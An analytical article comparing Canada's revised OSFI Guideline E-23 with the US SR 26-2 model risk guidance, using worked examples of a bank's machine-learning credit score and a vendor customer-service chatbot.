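Since Fairly AI published its white paper in 2022, supervisors in Canada and the United States have rewritten their model risk guidance. Canada's new guideline covers machine learning and generative AI (which produces text, images or code), but it doesn't take effect until 1 May 2027. The new US guidance is already in place and covers machine learning, but it excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own.

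Van Bruwaene doesn't respond to either text in his signed article or interviews, and neither does his company in its white paper or its announcement of the anch.AI purchase. Most of these sources are probably older than both texts, so they can't show what he or Asenion thinks of the new rules.

### Canada: one guideline for every model

The 2017 version of Guideline E-23 applied to deposit-taking institutions, mainly banks and trust companies. According to the Canadian law firm DWW, it covered only models that generate quantitative estimates. OSFI published the final revised version on 11 September 2025 and extended it to every financial institution it regulates, including insurers. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) notes that a 2023 draft also covered private pension plans. OSFI later dropped them, partly because other guidance already addresses pension risk.

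OSFI now defines a model as anything that uses assumptions or statistics to turn input data into "results", and it names AI and machine learning explicitly in the text. The change from "estimates" to "results" matters for generative AI because a paragraph of advice is a result but not a quantitative estimate, while a 3% chance of default is both. During the consultation, institutions complained that the definition was too broad. OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad".

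Risk ratings are meant to keep the work manageable. A bank has to identify all its models, but only those with more than negligible risk go into the full inventory and through the whole process. The rating takes account of the size of the portfolio, the model's complexity and autonomy, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. It determines how often and how thoroughly reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs and how senior its approver must be. OSFI wants banks to rate the risk before accounting for controls, so a bank can't use good monitoring to justify a lighter review of a high-risk model.

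In response to the consultation, OSFI also extended the time to prepare from the twelve months it had proposed to nearly twenty. Institutions had asked for three years. The 2017 version applies until May 2027.

### The United States: machine learning in, generative AI out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. In its bulletin, the OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook for examiners and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

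The Federal Reserve attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. In a news release, the OCC (2026) linked the revision to its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden".

The guidance now counts a quantitative method as a model only if it is "complex". According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also removed mathematical theory from the definition and excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, thinks the agencies wanted the guidance to cover fewer systems. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would presumably still count, even though staff ran it on spreadsheets, because it used statistical theory.

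The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC now want banks to focus on material models. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on it. A model that sets the terms of $20 billion in loans has high exposure, and its purpose is to manage financial risk. A model that predicts how many people will visit a branch on Friday is probably immaterial. The bank may only need to identify that model, monitor its performance and notice if it starts being used for something more important.

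The guidance keeps effective challenge but is looser than SR 11-7 in several ways. It no longer calls for a yearly review of every model. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, provided it considers suitable limits or closer monitoring. The agencies also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure, and they discuss internal audit only for banks that include it in model risk management.

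The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize even those banks merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The agencies say these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC's bulletin and news release repeat this reason without adding to it. It would be a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, but it is a weaker reason to exclude the technology from guidance made up almost entirely of broad principles. OSFI considered the same technology and decided to include it.

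The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management and governance to determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. They also promised to issue a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future." A July note from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned, and the agencies appear not to have issued it by early December.

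PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that US regulators had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations.

### A new credit score under both sets of rules

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets replaces its scorecard for personal loans with a machine-learning model. In Canada, even the 2017 guideline covers the new model, because the chance of default it produces is a quantitative estimate. In the United States, SR 26-2 covers it because it is neither generative nor agentic. The bank is well above the $30 billion threshold and would have trouble arguing that the model is immaterial.

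| Stage | Canada: Guideline E-23 from May 2027 | United States: SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | State the purpose, decide how explainable the score must be, consider bias and privacy | State the purpose, test the model, compare alternative assumptions where useful |
| Data | Show that the data are accurate, traceable and representative of applicants | Assess the quality and relevance of the data |
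| Review | Review independently before approval, after significant changes or breaches, and at intervals that depend on the risk rating | Validate, generally before first use, with timing and depth that depend on the model |
| Deployment | Test in the live system and assess cybersecurity risks beforehand | No separate stage, but users should understand the model's limits |
| Monitoring | Set thresholds, watch for drift, plan for failure | Check performance as products, customers and markets change |
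| Retirement | Warn those who rely on the model and keep it for a time as a benchmark or fallback | No provisions |

The last row applies to the old scorecard. In Canada, the bank would keep the scorecard for a set period as a fallback in case the new model fails.

OSFI lets each bank set its own criteria for when a model that retrains itself has become a different model. A bank might, for example, rescore the same 5,000 past applicants after each retraining and order a new review if more than 100 decisions change. It would also need to check whose decisions changed, because those applicants might all belong to one group.

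The two texts differ most on bias. OSFI wants the model's owner to consider biased outcomes and negative social effects before development begins, and includes customer impact in the risk rating. But it defines model risk as financial harm to the institution, including harm through its reputation, so an applicant's loss doesn't count as model risk in itself. SR 26-2 does not mention bias or discrimination. A US bank must obey fair-lending law, but a validator who followed only the guidance could approve an accurate model without comparing its decisions across groups. Van Bruwaene's test of whether the data include enough people from each protected group would fit better into a Canadian review.

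The texts also differ in force. If the US bank skipped validation, examiners could not criticise it solely for departing from the guidance. They would have to show that it had broken a law or that its practices were unsafe or unsound. OSFI describes its guideline as expectations that apply in proportion to an institution's size and risk, but it does not promise to withhold criticism of institutions that depart from them.

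A US bank with $5 billion in assets would usually fall outside SR 26-2, unless its models were unusually numerous or complex. It might still get questions from its state supervisor. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

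### A chatbot for customers

The $80 billion bank also buys a customer-service chatbot. One company supplies the chatbot, and another developed the language model inside it.

In Canada, the chatbot probably falls outside the 2017 guideline, because its answers aren't quantitative estimates. From May 2027 it will count as a model, and the bank will have to rate its risk. Institutions asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses, such as having ChatGPT summarise documents or write marketing emails. OSFI gave no blanket exemption but let them judge the risk of each use. A bank might reasonably rate the risk of a tool that summarises meeting notes as negligible, but it should not do the same for a chatbot that tells customers what it costs to repay a mortgage early, since someone may act on a wrong answer and lose thousands of dollars.

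The bank will then have to review a product it didn't build. Despite complaints about this, OSFI made no allowance for vendors that refuse to share documentation, and said each institution was responsible for getting what it needed. It added no special rules for fourth parties, such as the developer of the language model here, but said that reviews of a vendor's model should include other models that feed into it.

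Institutions also asked for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after installing them. OSFI refused, though it allows a bank to have an exceptions policy for limited uses before validation is complete. The refusal could be awkward for a bank if the developer changes its language model every few weeks. The bank would want a contract that lets it keep using an older version while it tests the new one.

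In the United States, SR 26-2 does not cover the same chatbot. If the bank has a national charter, the most relevant text is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that the OCC issued on 4 November. It covers the AI that banks use now, which the federal government has begun calling "super intelligence". The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and lists customer service among the uses it covers.

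The OCC's framework has sixteen components, one of which is model risk management. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no enforceable requirements and mostly describes what a bank "may" do. Before launching a customer chatbot, the bank may document what the chatbot is for, what it must not do, which customer records it can reach and when a person should take over. The bank may also choose between human-in-the-loop control, where someone approves each answer before the customer sees it, and human-on-the-loop control, where staff watch the conversations and can step in. Approving every answer would defeat the purpose of a busy chatbot, so human-on-the-loop control is more realistic for routine questions.

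Rules on outside suppliers also matter, and they are changing too. New guidance was still a proposal on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

The US boundary becomes hard to apply when the two systems work together. Suppose the chatbot asks loan applicants about their income, turns the answers into a number and passes it to the credit score. SR 26-2 covers the score but not the chatbot. But a validator has to assess the quality of the score's inputs, and so would have to find out how often the chatbot gets incomes wrong. American Banker's June opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes a similar chain, in which auditors follow a generative tool's output through a bank's credit models and into its loan-loss reserves. The exclusion therefore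 saves the bank less work than it seems to, at least where generative AI feeds a material model.

### Is a chatbot a model at all?

An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics objects to this way of classifying AI. It warns that an institution makes a category error if it mistakes AI for a model, a piece of software or a third-party service, and forces it into a framework that doesn't fit.

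This could happen with the chatbot. If the bank treats it as a model, validators will look for an estimate to compare with outcomes and find none. Software testers may expect the same question to get the same answer every time, but a language model's answers often vary. A department that treats it as an outside service may check the supplier's contract, finances and security without reading any of the chatbot's conversations. Each department could finish its checklist while customers were still getting wrong answers about their mortgages.

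The consultancy Protiviti (2026) partly supports this objection. It argues that generative and agentic AI pose risks beyond traditional model risk, and that both the 2011 and the 2026 US guidance have limitations in dealing with them. The American Banker article goes further and calls traditional validation before release "nearly impossible" for tools whose behaviour and uses keep changing. It contrasts them with older models, whose behaviour it says a bank could fully understand in advance. This overstates how well banks could understand older models, and even SR 11-7 did not rely only on checks before release.

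Supervisors' best reply is that banks can adapt their existing controls without a new regime. OSFI says its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The American Banker article raises doubts about validation but concludes that the first principles of governance still apply.

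The chatbot shows what adapting a control could involve. The bank can't back-test a default rate, but it can write 300 questions like those customers ask and have staff mark the answers. If all 300 are right, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%:

3 / 300 = 1%

This shortcut works only when the sample contains no errors and the questions are typical. Even then, the error rate could be just under 1%, which would mean almost 500 wrong answers a month if the chatbot handled 50,000 conversations with one question in each. The bank would need a larger sample for questions where mistakes are expensive, and a new one whenever the developer changed the language model. This is laborious, but banks already do this kind of outcomes analysis, and the validators can remain independent of the team that bought the chatbot.

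So the objection is a good argument against giving the chatbot to one department and forgetting about it, but a less convincing one for a new chatbot regime. Agents are a harder case because the danger depends heavily on what they have permission to do. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. SR 26-2 excludes both. OSFI counts autonomy towards a model's risk rating, but a high rating mainly brings more review and monitoring. If the chatbot could issue refunds, a $50 limit on each one would probably protect the bank better than another month of validation.
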